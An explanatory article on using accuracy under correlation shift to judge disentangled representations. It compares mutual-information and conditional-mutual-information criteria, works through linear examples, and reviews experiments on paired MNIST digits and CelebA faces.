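# Accuracy under correlation shift as a test of representation quality, compared with domain adaptation and domain generalisation benchmarks

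## Disentangled representations and correlated factors

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers that part of a model, called the encoder, computes from an input such as a photograph. Later steps, such as deciding whether the person in the photograph is smiling, use those numbers instead of the pixels. Researchers call a representation disentangled if it keeps separate properties of the thing observed in separate numbers, such as the smile in some and the person's sex in others.

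Many scores measure how well a representation separates the properties of the data. Most of them assume that these properties vary independently, which is seldom true of real data. Accuracy under correlation shift is a measure for data whose properties are correlated. Researchers train a model on data in which two properties tend to occur together, test it on data in which they occur together less often or the pattern is reversed, and treat the accuracy as a sign of how well the representation separated them.

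CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as Male and Smiling. Each attribute is a factor of variation, or factor, meaning a property that varies across the data. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) train an encoder that turns each face into ten numbers, which they divide into two blocks called subspaces, one for Male and one for Smiling. A readout, here a linear classifier, then predicts Smiling from the smile subspace alone, and another predicts Male from the sex subspace alone. In symbols, the encoder turns an image x into z = (z₁, z₂), and the readout Rₖ gives the estimate ŝₖ = Rₖzₖ of the factor sₖ.

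Accurate predictions from each subspace don't show that the two subspaces are separate. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions about smiles, but it doesn't prevent the encoder from putting some information about the jawline or haircut into the smile subspace if that helps. The readout would then predict smiles partly from the jawline or haircut.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement has no widely accepted formal definition, though most people share the intuition that a change in one factor should change one part of the representation. They trained more than 14,000 models and could not confirm that disentangled representations reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks, which is one of the hoped-for benefits.

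### The standard scores

Several of the scores use mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. For quantities x and y with a limited number of values it is

I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when x and y are independent. Take 1,000 faces, half of them men and half of them smiling. If sex and smiling are independent, each of the four combinations has 250 faces and the MI is zero. Now suppose that 450 of the 500 men smile and only 50 of the 500 women do. The correlation between the two factors is then 0.8 and the MI is 0.53 bits. One bit is all there is to know about an evenly split yes-or-no factor, so the sex of a face supplies about half of what one would need to know whether it smiles.

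The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, one computes the MI between the factor and every single number in the representation, takes the largest value, and subtracts the second largest. Dividing by the factor's entropy H (its total uncertainty, one bit for Smiling in the example) puts the result between 0 and 1, and the score is the average over the K factors:

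MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best number; sₖ) − I(second-best number; sₖ) ] / H(sₖ).

The metric uses the gap rather than the largest value alone because several numbers can each hold a good deal of information about the same factor, as happens when every number is a blend of smile and sex. In that case the largest value can still be fairly high, while the gap is close to zero.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together known as DCI. To compute them, one trains a regression to predict each factor from the whole representation, then measures how important each number in the representation was for each prediction. A number's disentanglement score is one minus the entropy of the shares of its importance that go to each factor, with the entropy scaled to run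 from 0 to 1. A number that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a number that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall disentanglement score is an average that gives more weight to the numbers that matter more. Completeness is the same calculation done for each factor, and it is higher when one number carries the factor than when many share it. Informativeness is the regression's prediction error.

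Intervention-based scores are computed by holding a factor fixed. For the β-VAE score, the experimenter picks a factor, such as smiling, and draws pairs of faces that agree on it but otherwise differ at random. The numbers in the representation that encode smiling should barely differ within each pair. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from the average differences, and its accuracy is the score. For the FactorVAE score, the experimenter fixes a factor at one value for a whole batch of faces and finds the number that varies least. The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures the largest change in the numbers encoding one factor when the other factors change.

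These last scores can be too high. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) describes a representation in which every number mixed two factors equally, yet the β-VAE score was perfect.

### What happens when most of the men smile

Carbonneau and colleagues also observe that all of these scores assume independent factors. This caused few problems for a long time, because the factors in the test data were independent. Eastwood and Williams varied the pose and colour of a computer-generated teapot independently, and *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) lists the field's most popular datasets as having perfectly independent factors, unlike photographs of people.

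A representation that perfectly separated the factors in the 1,000 faces with a correlation of 0.8 could consist of two numbers, one equal to the smile label and the other equal to the sex label. The smile number would still carry 0.53 bits of information about sex, because the smile label does. The gap for each factor would be 1 − 0.53, giving a MIG of 0.47. The same encoder would score 1 on independent data. The lost 0.53 is due to the correlation between smiling and sex in the photographs, and no change to the encoder could recover it without making the representation worse.

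Fixing one factor causes a similar problem. If the experimenter fixes smiling at "yes", nine in ten of the faces are men's, so the variance of the number that encodes sex also falls, to just over a third of its usual value. With a perfect encoder, the number that encodes smiling still varies least, but the margin is smaller and real encoders are noisy.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, tested disentanglement metrics on constructed data with four factors of five values each. They varied how dependent the factors were and how much the representation mixed them. At the highest dependence, MIG and the FactorVAE score never reached their maximum, even for a representation with no mixing.

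The evidence on DCI is mixed. In the same experiment, its disentanglement and completeness scores hardly changed as the factors became more dependent. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) also used hand-built representations to rule out training error, but found that correlation lowers the DCI disentanglement score of a correct representation. The difference probably depends on how the regression assigns importance. If it predicts the smile perfectly from the smile number alone, the score stays high, but if it spreads its weight over every number that correlates with the smile, the score drops. The criticism that standard scores penalise correct representations is therefore well supported for MIG but holds only sometimes for DCI.

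Correlated factors can also make a score too high. Joshi and colleagues examined another common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each number in the representation with a factor according to how strongly they correlate. When the factors were strongly correlated, a thoroughly mixed representation scored 0.97 out of 1, because a blend of two factors that nearly always agree correlates well with both.

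One way to avoid this problem is to train on correlated data but compute the scores on data in which the factors are uncorrelated. Funke and colleagues did this as a secondary check, and *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) follows their procedure for MI and for DCI's informativeness score. The scores still have other limitations. Because they require one number per factor, Funke and colleagues had to reduce their face representation from ten numbers to two to apply them. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were then at or very close to 1 for every training method they compared.

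### Separation that allows for correlation

If a perfect smile subspace must carry some information about sex, the definition of disentangled has to leave room for it. Conditional mutual information (CMI) does so. It measures how much x still helps in guessing y once one knows a third quantity w:

I(x; y | w) = Σ p(w) Σ p(x, y | w) log₂ [ p(x, y | w) / ( p(x | w) p(y | w) ) ],

with the outer sum over the values of w and the inner one over pairs of x and y. Funke and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known curiosity: countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head. Much of the link runs through wealth, so among countries of equal wealth chocolate consumption is a poorer guide to the number of laureates. CMI is not always the smaller of the two quantities, though. Two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who knows whether they matched can work out one from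 the other.

For the 1,000 faces, we can compare a smile subspace that holds only the smile with one that also holds a hidden copy of the person's sex.

| What the smile subspace holds | MI with sex | CMI with sex, given smiling |
|---|---|---|
| The smile only | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| The smile and a copy of sex | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

MI is above zero in both rows, so it can't by itself distinguish leakage from overlap due to the correlation between factors. CMI is zero for the clean subspace and positive for the leaky one. This gives a usable definition of disentanglement for correlated factors, which is that each subspace holds its own factor and, given that factor, no further information about the others. The first condition is needed because an empty subspace also has a CMI of zero. Almudévar and Ortega write the second condition as I(z₁; s₂ | s₁) = 0. Funke and colleagues state a closely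 related condition between the subspaces themselves, I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

Earlier methods pushed the unconditional MI between subspaces to zero during training. Funke and colleagues prove that this loses information when the factors are correlated. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(zₖ; sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one k, which means that at least one subspace lacks some information about its own factor. If both subspaces were complete, one could recover the smile from one and the sex from the other, and since smile and sex depend on each other, the subspaces would too.

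### The proposal

A correlation shift is any difference, in strength or in sign, between the correlation of two factors in the training data, c, and their correlation in the test data, c′. When both factors are evenly split, as in the example, the combinations that are rare in training (men who don't smile and women who do) make up a share (1 − c′)/2 of the test data. That is 10% when c′ is 0.8, 50% when c′ is zero, and 90% when c′ is −0.8. A model that fails on most of the rare faces can still look accurate on test data that resemble the training data, but not when c′ is −0.8.

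Funke and colleagues propose measuring disentanglement by training a model at correlation c and testing its accuracy at a different correlation c′. They reason that a model has not separated two factors if it cannot predict one well for some values of the other. For example, if a smile detector works on men who smile but fails on men who don't, its predictions depend on the sex of the face as well as the smile. This can happen in a model trained with full labels. The measure needs only labelled test data and a way of changing the correlation between factors. It requires no estimate of mutual information and sets no limit on the size of a subspace. It resembles the tests used in domain adaptation and domain generalisation, which study models that must work on data unlike their training data.

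If most men in the data smile, a model that uses this correlation will make fewer mistakes on such data, particularly when the picture is unclear, so one could object to counting this against the model. Träuble and colleagues discuss this objection using foot length and body height, which a model could easily merge into a single number for "size". They argue that the merged representation will work badly when the population changes, say to a different sex or age group. It also makes it hard to vary one factor without the other, and it causes problems when one of the factors is a protected characteristic. These are good reasons to keep the factors separate, but they depend on what the model is for. Funke and colleagues concede that their approach requires knowing beforehand which correlations a model should not use. They chose Male and Smiling because neither causes the other.

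### Who bears the errors

A poorly separated representation leads to more errors for some groups of people than others, even before any shift takes place. With a training correlation of 0.8 and validation data of the same mix, Funke and colleagues found that ordinary training gave wrong predictions for 49% of non-smiling men and 33% of smiling women, the two rare groups. The error rates for the two common groups were 4% and 5%. Penalising the CMI between the subspaces reduced the rare groups' error rates to 25% and 19%, but raised the common groups' to 9%. Penalising plain MI reduced the rare groups' error rates to 26% and 11%, but raised the common groups' to 24% and 28%, much as one would expect from the proof. Average accuracy at the training correlation would hide most of the trouble with ordinary training, since nine faces in ten belong to the groups it handles well.

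Misjudging a smile is harmless, but a lending or hiring model with the same pattern of errors, and with sex or ethnicity as the second factor, would reliably give the wrong answer for people who are atypical of their group. In a study of 4,260 models, Träuble and colleagues measured unfairness as the amount of information about a protected factor contained in predictions of another factor. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation in the training data.

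In medicine, the second factor may come from the scanner or the hospital's routines rather than the patient. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, point out that traces of these can correlate with a disease in the training images, so a model can use them as a substitute for signs of the disease. One of their tests uses chest X-rays, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the condition to detect and the patient's sex as the potentially misleading factor. They use the same arrangement of encoder, two subspaces and linear readouts as Funke and colleagues. Across their three datasets, methods that discourage such shortcuts improved classification when the training correlation was strong, and combining them with rebalanced training data gave the best results. The patient mix often differs between hospitals, so a hospital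 that adopts a model trained elsewhere may well be running it at a c′ that nobody has measured.

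## Why a change in correlation exposes an entangled representation

Funke and colleagues begin with a problem that has two factors, two measurements and only linear predictors. They start there because everything in it can be calculated exactly, whereas nobody can work out on paper what the best encoder would do with a photograph of a face.

### Two factors, each measured with some error

The encoder receives the measurements

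x = As + n,

where s = (s₁, s₂) holds the two factors, A is a matrix that blends them, and n is random noise. Factors and noise both follow normal distributions. In the worked example A is the identity matrix I, so nothing is blended: x₁ is s₁ plus some noise, and x₂ is s₂ plus some noise. Foot length and body height, which Träuble and colleagues used as an example, fit this well. Let s₁ be a person's foot length and s₂ their height, both rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and suppose that someone measured both with a bad tape measure. The training correlation c is 0.8. The covariance matrix of the factors, C_s, then has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The noise has covariance C_n = σ²I, which means that each measurement has an error of variance σ² and that the two errors are unrelated.

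A disentangled representation would keep x₁ in one subspace and x₂ in the other. Ordinary supervised training does something else, because it only minimises the average squared error. Write the prediction of foot length as ŝ₁ = ax₁ + bx₂. At the minimum, the error s₁ − ŝ₁ has to be uncorrelated with both measurements, since otherwise a small change in a or b would reduce it. This gives two equations, one for each measurement:

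1 = a(1 + σ²) + bc

c = ac + b(1 + σ²)

The same equations for both factors together, in matrix form, give the predictor ŝ = C_s(C_s + C_n)⁻¹x. The solution for foot length is

a = (1 + σ² − c²)/D and b = cσ²/D, with D = (1 + σ²)² − c².

The weight b on the "wrong" measurement is proportional to both the correlation and the noise. If x₁ were exact, height would add no information and b would be zero. Because x₁ is noisy, it leaves some doubt about foot length, and height reduces that doubt, since tall people usually have long feet.

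With σ² = 0.1, D is 1.21 − 0.64 = 0.57, so a is 0.46/0.57 = 0.81 and b is 0.08/0.57 = 0.14. Suppose two people's feet both measure 1 (one standard deviation above average). The predicted foot length is 1.09 for the person whose height measurement is 2, and 0.67 for the person whose height measurement is −1.

Funke and colleagues report these weights. They print the noise covariance as 0.01·I, but that value gives weights of 0.97 and 0.02, and none of their results follow from it. All of their results follow from 0.1·I, apart from one scaling factor discussed below.

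The foot-length subspace is the single number z₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, and the height subspace is the same formula with the weights swapped, so each contains some of the other's measurement. The conditional mutual information between the two subspaces, given the true foot length, is 0.14 bits. It would be zero if they were separate.

### What happens to the error when the correlation changes

The prediction error is

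ŝ₁ − s₁ = (a − 1)s₁ + bs₂ + an₁ + bn₂,

and on test data with correlation c′ its variance is

E(c′) = (1 − a)² + b² − 2(1 − a)bc′ + σ²(a² + b²).

Since s₁ has variance one, the share of variance explained is 1 − E(c′). Only the third term depends on c′. It arises because the predictor gives x₁ a weight of 0.81 when the full signal would need 1, and the contribution from height makes up part of the difference as long as height and foot length are positively correlated.

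At c′ = 0.8, the four terms are 0.037 + 0.020 − 0.043 + 0.067 = 0.081, so the predictor explains 91.9% of the variance. At c′ = 0, the third term is zero, so the error rises to 0.124 and the variance explained falls to 87.6%. At c′ = −0.8, the third term becomes positive and adds to the error, which lowers the variance explained to 83.3%. Funke and colleagues report the first two percentages.

In training, the sum of the two factors varies a lot and their difference very little, while the noise affects both equally. The predictor therefore shrinks the measured sum by 5% and the measured difference by a third. This is sensible in training, where measurement error may well explain why someone appears to have long feet and a short body. In a population where foot length and height are independent, such people are common and the mismatch is mostly real, but the predictor still removes a third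 of it. These people correspond to the non-smiling men in the face data.

The correlation between the predictions also shows the mixing. In training it is 0.85, higher than the 0.80 between the factors and the 0.73 between the measurements. On test data with independent factors, it is still 0.34.

| Training objective | Weights on x₁ and x₂ when predicting s₁ | c′ = 0.8 | c′ = 0 | c′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
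| Supervised loss alone | 0.81, 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Supervised loss, MI forced to zero | 1.07, −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Supervised loss, CMI forced to zero | 0.91, 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

### Why forcing the subspaces to be independent fails

The obvious remedy is to require the two subspaces to share no information. For normally distributed quantities, zero mutual information means zero correlation, so the task is to find two uncorrelated combinations of x₁ and x₂ that predict the factors as well as possible.

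The sum and the difference of the measurements are already uncorrelated, and Funke and colleagues construct z₁ and z₂ from them. They rescale both to variance one, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees to bring each number as close as possible to its own factor. This gives z₁ = 1.28x₁ − 0.55x₂. The best readout multiplies z₁ by 0.84, producing the weights 1.07 and −0.46 in the table.

The negative weight means the foot-length prediction goes down as height goes up. For someone one standard deviation above average on both measurements, this model predicts a foot length of only 0.61, while the purely supervised predictor gives 0.95. Tall people with long feet are typical of the training data, yet the model badly underestimates their foot length.

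This is an instance of the result mentioned earlier, Proposition 3.1 in the same work, that independent subspaces can't both be complete when their factors are correlated. Funke and colleagues prove it by contradiction. They assume both subspaces are complete and calculate the information common to all four variables (two factors, two subspaces) in two ways. One gives I(s₁; s₂), which is positive, and the other gives a quantity that can't be positive.

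The chain rule for mutual information leads to a slightly stronger statement. Let H(s₁ | z₁) be the uncertainty about s₁ that remains once z₁ is known. Then

H(s₁ | z₁) + H(s₂ | z₂) ≥ I(s₁; s₂) − I(z₁; z₂).

Information the factors share must either appear in both subspaces or be missing from at least one. For the 1,000 faces with a correlation of 0.8, smiling and sex share 0.53 bits. Independent subspaces would therefore lack at least 0.53 of the two bits needed to know both factors, and this information could be missing from one subspace or split between the two.

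In the linear example, the model with independent subspaces does worse under shift with perfect measurements than with noisy ones. With no noise, it explains (1 + √(1 − c²))/2 of the variance at the training correlation, which is 80% when c is 0.8. This falls to 44% at c′ = 0 and 9% at c′ = −0.8. The subspaces are also independent only at the training correlation. In the noisy example, they have a correlation of −0.73 on test data with independent factors.

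### Why conditioning on a factor works

The aim, then, is to remove the dependence that the encoder has added and leave alone the dependence that comes from the factors. Funke and colleagues explain how conditioning does this with a small causal graph. The two factors have a common cause, each factor influences its own subspace, and there are no other arrows:

z₁ ← s₁ ← common cause → s₂ → z₂.

Information can pass along this chain, so z₁ and z₂ are dependent even when the encoder is perfect. Conditioning on either s₁ or s₂ blocks the chain, so z₁ then gives no further information about z₂ and the CMI is zero.

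Adding an arrow from s₂ to z₁ represents height leaking into the foot-length subspace. Fixing s₁ then no longer separates the subspaces, because both still depend on s₂. Fixing s₂ would cut this new path and, without noise, hide the leak completely. The CMI therefore has to be zero given each factor, because each condition detects leaks in one direction.

The argument doesn't require identifying or measuring the common cause, because every path between the subspaces runs through the factors. For the same reason, it works equally well when there is no common cause and the correlation arose because one factor influences the other or because of how someone selected the data.

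In the linear example one can check directly which encoders satisfy the two conditions. Let

z₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ and z₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂.

Among people with the same true foot length, x₁ varies only through measurement error, with variance 0.1. Height still varies, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so x₂ has variance 0.46. The two measurements are independent within this group. The subspaces are uncorrelated there if

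0.1·w₁₁w₂₁ + 0.46·w₁₂w₂₂ = 0,

and among people of the same true height if

0.46·w₁₁w₂₁ + 0.1·w₁₂w₂₂ = 0.

Both equations hold only if w₁₁w₂₁ and w₁₂w₂₂ are each zero, so no measurement can contribute to both subspaces. That leaves the correct assignment, the swapped one, and cases in which a subspace is empty. CMI alone can't distinguish these, but the supervised loss can, because the swapped assignment explains only 58% of the variance and an empty subspace explains nothing about its factor.

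With b = 0, the term containing c′ disappears from the error formula, so the variance explained is the same at every test correlation. Its value depends on the readout. Funke and colleagues give the identity matrix as the readout for this model, which recovers the factors exactly when there is no noise. With noise of variance 0.1, this readout explains 90.0% of the variance, not the 90.9% they report. To get 90.9%, the readout must multiply each measurement by 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.909, the usual correction for noise. This scaling does not affect whether the representation is disentangled.

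The example favours CMI in one respect, because the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a stretched tape measure had affected both readings, x₁ and x₂ would remain correlated even among people with the same foot length. The encoder that keeps them separate would have a positive CMI, and a strict penalty would push training away from that encoder. In photographs, blur or poor lighting could easily affect the evidence for two factors at once.

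### Without noise there is little to measure

For the model trained with the supervised loss alone, the loss of explained variance between the training correlation and c′ = 0 is

2c²σ⁴(1 + σ²)/D².

When the noise is small, halving its variance reduces the drop in accuracy to about a quarter of its size. When the noise is very large, the drop is also small, because the predictor's accuracy is already low. With c = 0.8, the formula gives the following figures.

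| Noise variance σ² | Supervised loss alone, c′ = 0.8 | Supervised loss alone, c′ = 0 | Drop, in points | CMI forced to zero, any c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.1 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 4.3 | 90.9% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 22.7 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 4.2% | 9.7 | 9.1% |

The training correlation matters just as much. With a noise variance of 0.1, the drop is 0.3 points for c = 0.4, 4.3 points for c = 0.8 and 21 points for c = 0.95. Funke and colleagues varied both quantities and found the same pattern, with the largest drop at strong correlations and intermediate noise. They had to cover parts of the handwritten digits in MNIST because the original images were too clean to show the effect.

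A small drop could therefore come from either a well-separated representation or clean data. Drops measured on two datasets also aren't comparable unless the noise is similar, because the difference in drops might come entirely from the images.

This happens only when the noise is in the measurements. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, derive the same least-squares formula in a study of fairness and explain the reason in general terms. The best prediction for a given input doesn't depend on how common that input is if the model is given the true features, but it does if noise has been added to them, because the prediction must then take into account which true values were likely in the first place. More data won't help, since their analysis already assumes an unlimited amount.

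Khani and Liang also consider a model that knows which of two groups a person belongs to. With a single noisy feature, the best linear predictor gives group membership a weight proportional to the difference between the group averages and to σ²/(σ_z² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and σ_z² is the variance of the true feature within a group. The weight is zero without noise and grows as noise increases. In tests on data about crime rates, school grades and law students, the weight also grew with added noise where the groups had different averages.

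"No noise, no drop" has exceptions that matter for neural networks. One is regularisation, the common practice of penalising large weights during training. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. In their example picture, the core part is a boat and the spurious part is the blue background. To measure how much a model uses the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and calculate how strongly the output still varies with the original label.

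Without a penalty, and with enough data, this quantity is zero on average, even if the labels are noisy. With a ridge penalty (a penalty λ on the sum of the squared weights), it is positive, because the penalty enters the formula in the same place as the noise variance. With perfect measurements of foot length and height, unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the regression weights would again be 0.81 and 0.14.

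A penalty may also be present even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks with far more parameters than necessary on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the networks used the spurious part even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. If this network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as a ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of that penalty depends partly on the network's non-linear function.

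Having too few examples can also produce the effect without noise. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and standard methods tend to choose the smallest. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses noiseless linear regression of this kind. In one of its examples, the model could fit the data with the core features alone, but it gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 because that fits the data equally well with smaller weights overall. The linear example of Funke and colleagues leaves out both mechanisms, so a drop in accuracy on real images need not come from noise in them.

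### The model that fails is the best one at the training correlation

In the linear example, the model with the drop is the best possible model at the training correlation, so the drop is not a sign of bad training. When everything is normally distributed, C_s(C_s + C_n)⁻¹x is the average of the true factors among all cases with the measurements x, and no other function of x, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error at that correlation. Any model that does better at c′ = 0 must therefore do worse at c = 0.8.

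With a noise variance of 0.1, separating the factors loses about one point, 90.9% against 91.9%. Whether separation is worth that loss depends on how far the correlation is likely to move. The mixed predictor is better when c′ is above 0.61 and worse when it is below. The case for separation is stronger if the correlation could just as well be reversed. The error is linear in c′, so the average of a predictor's errors at c′ and −c′ equals its error at zero. No predictor has a smaller error at zero than the separated one, so none can have a better worst case over the two.

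The loss isn't always so small. At a noise variance of 1 it is 9.5 points, and something similar happens with yes-or-no factors. Suppose that in the 1,000 faces, sex is obvious but the smile is blurred, so the evidence for a smile is +1 for a smile or −1 for none, plus noise of variance 1. A classifier that ignores sex puts the cut-off at zero and is right 84% of the time in every group. But nine in ten of the men smile, so a classifier can do better by lowering the cut-off for men to −½ ln 9, or about −1.1, and raising it by the same amount for women.

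Its accuracy at the training correlation is 93%, nine points higher. It misclassifies 54% of the non-smiling men but only 2% of the smiling men. These error rates are close to the 49% and 5% that Funke and colleagues found for ordinary training on real faces, although nobody fitted the example to those figures. Its accuracy falls to 72% at c′ = 0 and to 51%, barely above chance, at c′ = −0.8.

This is a problem because models are usually chosen by comparing candidates on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In both examples, that comparison picks the mixed model. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for the ridge penalty. Given enough data and a standardised core feature, the penalty with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in a range where the model's use of the spurious part is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty in the usual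 way therefore produces a model that uses the background.

Retraining after a shift helps only gradually. Khani and Liang study a model that uses group membership, trained on one batch of data where the groups' averages differ and K batches where they are equal. The gap between the groups' average errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. A model without access to group membership has no such gap once the averages are equal.

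## How the test is run, and what it found on digits and faces

For foot length and height, a formula gives the error at every test correlation. With photographs, an experimenter has to build datasets with the right correlations and measure the accuracy on each. Funke and colleagues did this with pairs of handwritten digits and with the CelebA faces. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two labelled factors, neither of which causes the other, and check that the data contain all four combinations of their values.
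2. Draw a training set in which the factors have correlation c. If both are evenly split, each of the two common combinations makes up (1 + c)/4 of the images and each of the two rare ones (1 − c)/4. At c = 0.8 the shares are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%.
3. Train the encoder together with one linear readout per subspace.
4. Measure accuracy on new images at a range of test correlations c′, including the training value, zero and negative values.
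5. Do the same for a model trained on uncorrelated data, and use its accuracy as a reference.

If one factor causes the other, their correlation will probably persist in new data, so a model can reasonably rely on it. An open mouth and a smile would therefore be a poor pair of factors for the test.

Splitting each factor evenly keeps the arithmetic simple and allows stronger correlations. If only 20% of the people in a dataset were men and half of everyone smiled, the correlation could not exceed 0.5, because most of the smiling people would be women even if every man smiled. The training sets should also be the same size at every c, since otherwise accuracy could fall just because there were fewer images.

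The reference model shows how hard the images are to classify when there is no correlation to exploit. The comparison is imperfect because, with four equal groups, the reference model was trained on five times as many examples of each rare combination as a model trained at c = 0.8. Part of its advantage may come from these extra examples.

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same test in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. They trained on images whose two labels agreed 95% of the time, a correlation of 0.9. They tested on held-out images with the same correlation, on a balanced set (c′ = 0) and on an inverted set (c′ = −0.9).

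### Training the subspaces apart

The test works on any model that predicts two labelled factors. Funke and colleagues used it to compare the three training objectives from the linear example: the supervised loss alone, with an MI penalty, and with a CMI penalty. Neither penalty has a formula for images, so they trained a second network, called a discriminator, to detect dependence between the subspaces, and trained the encoder to prevent the discriminator from detecting any.

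A batch might contain 100 images, each showing two digits side by side. Every digit is a 3 or an 8, and the two digits match in 90 of the images. For each image, the encoder computes a left subspace z₁ and a right subspace z₂. The algorithm takes the images whose left digit is a 3, about 50 of them, and randomly shuffles the right subspaces among them. It does the same for the images whose left digit is an 8, then repeats the process for the right digit. The discriminator learns to distinguish the original pairs from the shuffled ones.

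If the encoder has separated the digits, the discriminator can't do better than chance, because nine in ten images with a 3 on the left have a 3 on the right both before and after the shuffle. If z₁ also holds a hidden copy of the right digit, that copy always agrees with z₂ in the original pairs but disagrees in 18% of the shuffled pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The discriminator can learn to recognise these mismatches.

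Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair is original, z′ an original pair and z″ a shuffled one. For each factor the discriminator tries to lower

log D(z″) + log(1 − D(z′)),

which is low when it gives shuffled pairs a low probability and original pairs a high one. The encoder tries to lower the classification loss plus

log(1 − D(z″)) + log D(z′),

which rewards it for the opposite. With more than two factors, the algorithm leaves the subspace of one factor in place and shuffles all the others as a block. One discriminator can serve every factor if it also receives the label value that the shuffled images share.

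In its standard form, this kind of adversarial training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between original and shuffled pairs. The procedure never computes the CMI itself, but the divergence is zero under the same condition as the CMI. The target is therefore the same, though training may approach it differently.

The MI penalty is computed the same way, except that the shuffling ignores the labels. The digits then match in 90% of the original pairs but only 50% of the shuffled ones. A discriminator can use this difference to tell the two sets apart even if the encoder is perfect, and the encoder can only prevent this by discarding information about the digits.

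The CMI penalty requires a lot of computation and applies only to factors with a limited set of values. The computation per batch grows in proportion to the number of factors and to the number of values each can take. Each run on the digits or faces took about 12 hours on one graphics card. For the digits, Funke and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates (the size of the training steps) for the encoder, the readouts and the discriminator. With three candidate values for each, a full search would cover 27 combinations. Adversarial training can be sensitive to these choices. In a simpler experiment with the MI penalty, the best learning rate depended on the noise, the strength of the correlation and the number of factors.

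The same penalty can be useful where there are no readouts to train. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Adding it to an existing algorithm improved performance after a correlation shift, and the agent could continue learning without a setback.

### Threes and eights

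Funke and colleagues first tried artificial data with two, four or ten yes-or-no factors, each measured with noise. The CMI model performed well under the correlation shifts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not train its encoder. They already knew the best encoder, which passes each measurement straight to its own subspace, so they used that and only confirmed that a discriminator could not beat chance on it. Only the image experiments can therefore show whether the training procedure works.

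The test can't make ten yes-or-no factors all strongly negatively correlated with one another. If the first is the opposite of the second and the second is the opposite of the third, the first and third must agree. For ten evenly split factors with the same correlation between every pair, the lowest possible correlation is −1/9. The experiments on artificial data with four and ten factors therefore used only positive test correlations.

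The digit task used 3s and 8s from MNIST, placed two to an image, side by side, with parts of each covered by a separate mask. 3s and 8s look alike and are easy to confuse when partly covered. Each digit was scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder was a plain network with three layers of 50 units, which turned the image into ten numbers, five for each digit. To control the correlation, a combination such as 3 and 8 was drawn first, and then a random image of each digit was picked.

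Using two digits avoids a problem with the more common choice of a digit and its colour. Colour is usually much easier to recognise than shape, so those two factors could produce different errors for reasons unrelated to disentanglement. Two digits are the same kind of factor and equally hard to recognise, so a leak in either direction should be about equally damaging.

They then tested the models at correlations from −1 to 1, where −1 means that the two digits never match. Models trained with the supervised loss alone or with the MI penalty became less accurate when the correlation changed. Accuracy with the CMI penalty stayed much more stable.

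### Smiling men

The face experiment used 10,260 training images from CelebA and again a small three-layer encoder. Funke and colleagues added no noise, since the photographs and their labels are already noisy enough. They trained models at correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8, the training set had 4,617 smiling men, 4,617 non-smiling women, 513 non-smiling men and 513 smiling women. They tested each model at its training correlation, at zero correlation, and on a set where most women smiled and most men didn't.

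The CMI penalty helped most at medium and high training correlations and did no harm at low ones. Müller and Berens found something similar with digits whose line thickness was correlated with their value. Their methods gained little over ordinary training until the two labels agreed in more than 85% of the training images (a correlation of 0.7). At 95% agreement, most gained about 5 to 10 points on a test set with the correlation inverted, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. An experimenter who trained only at a weak correlation could easily conclude that these methods make no difference.

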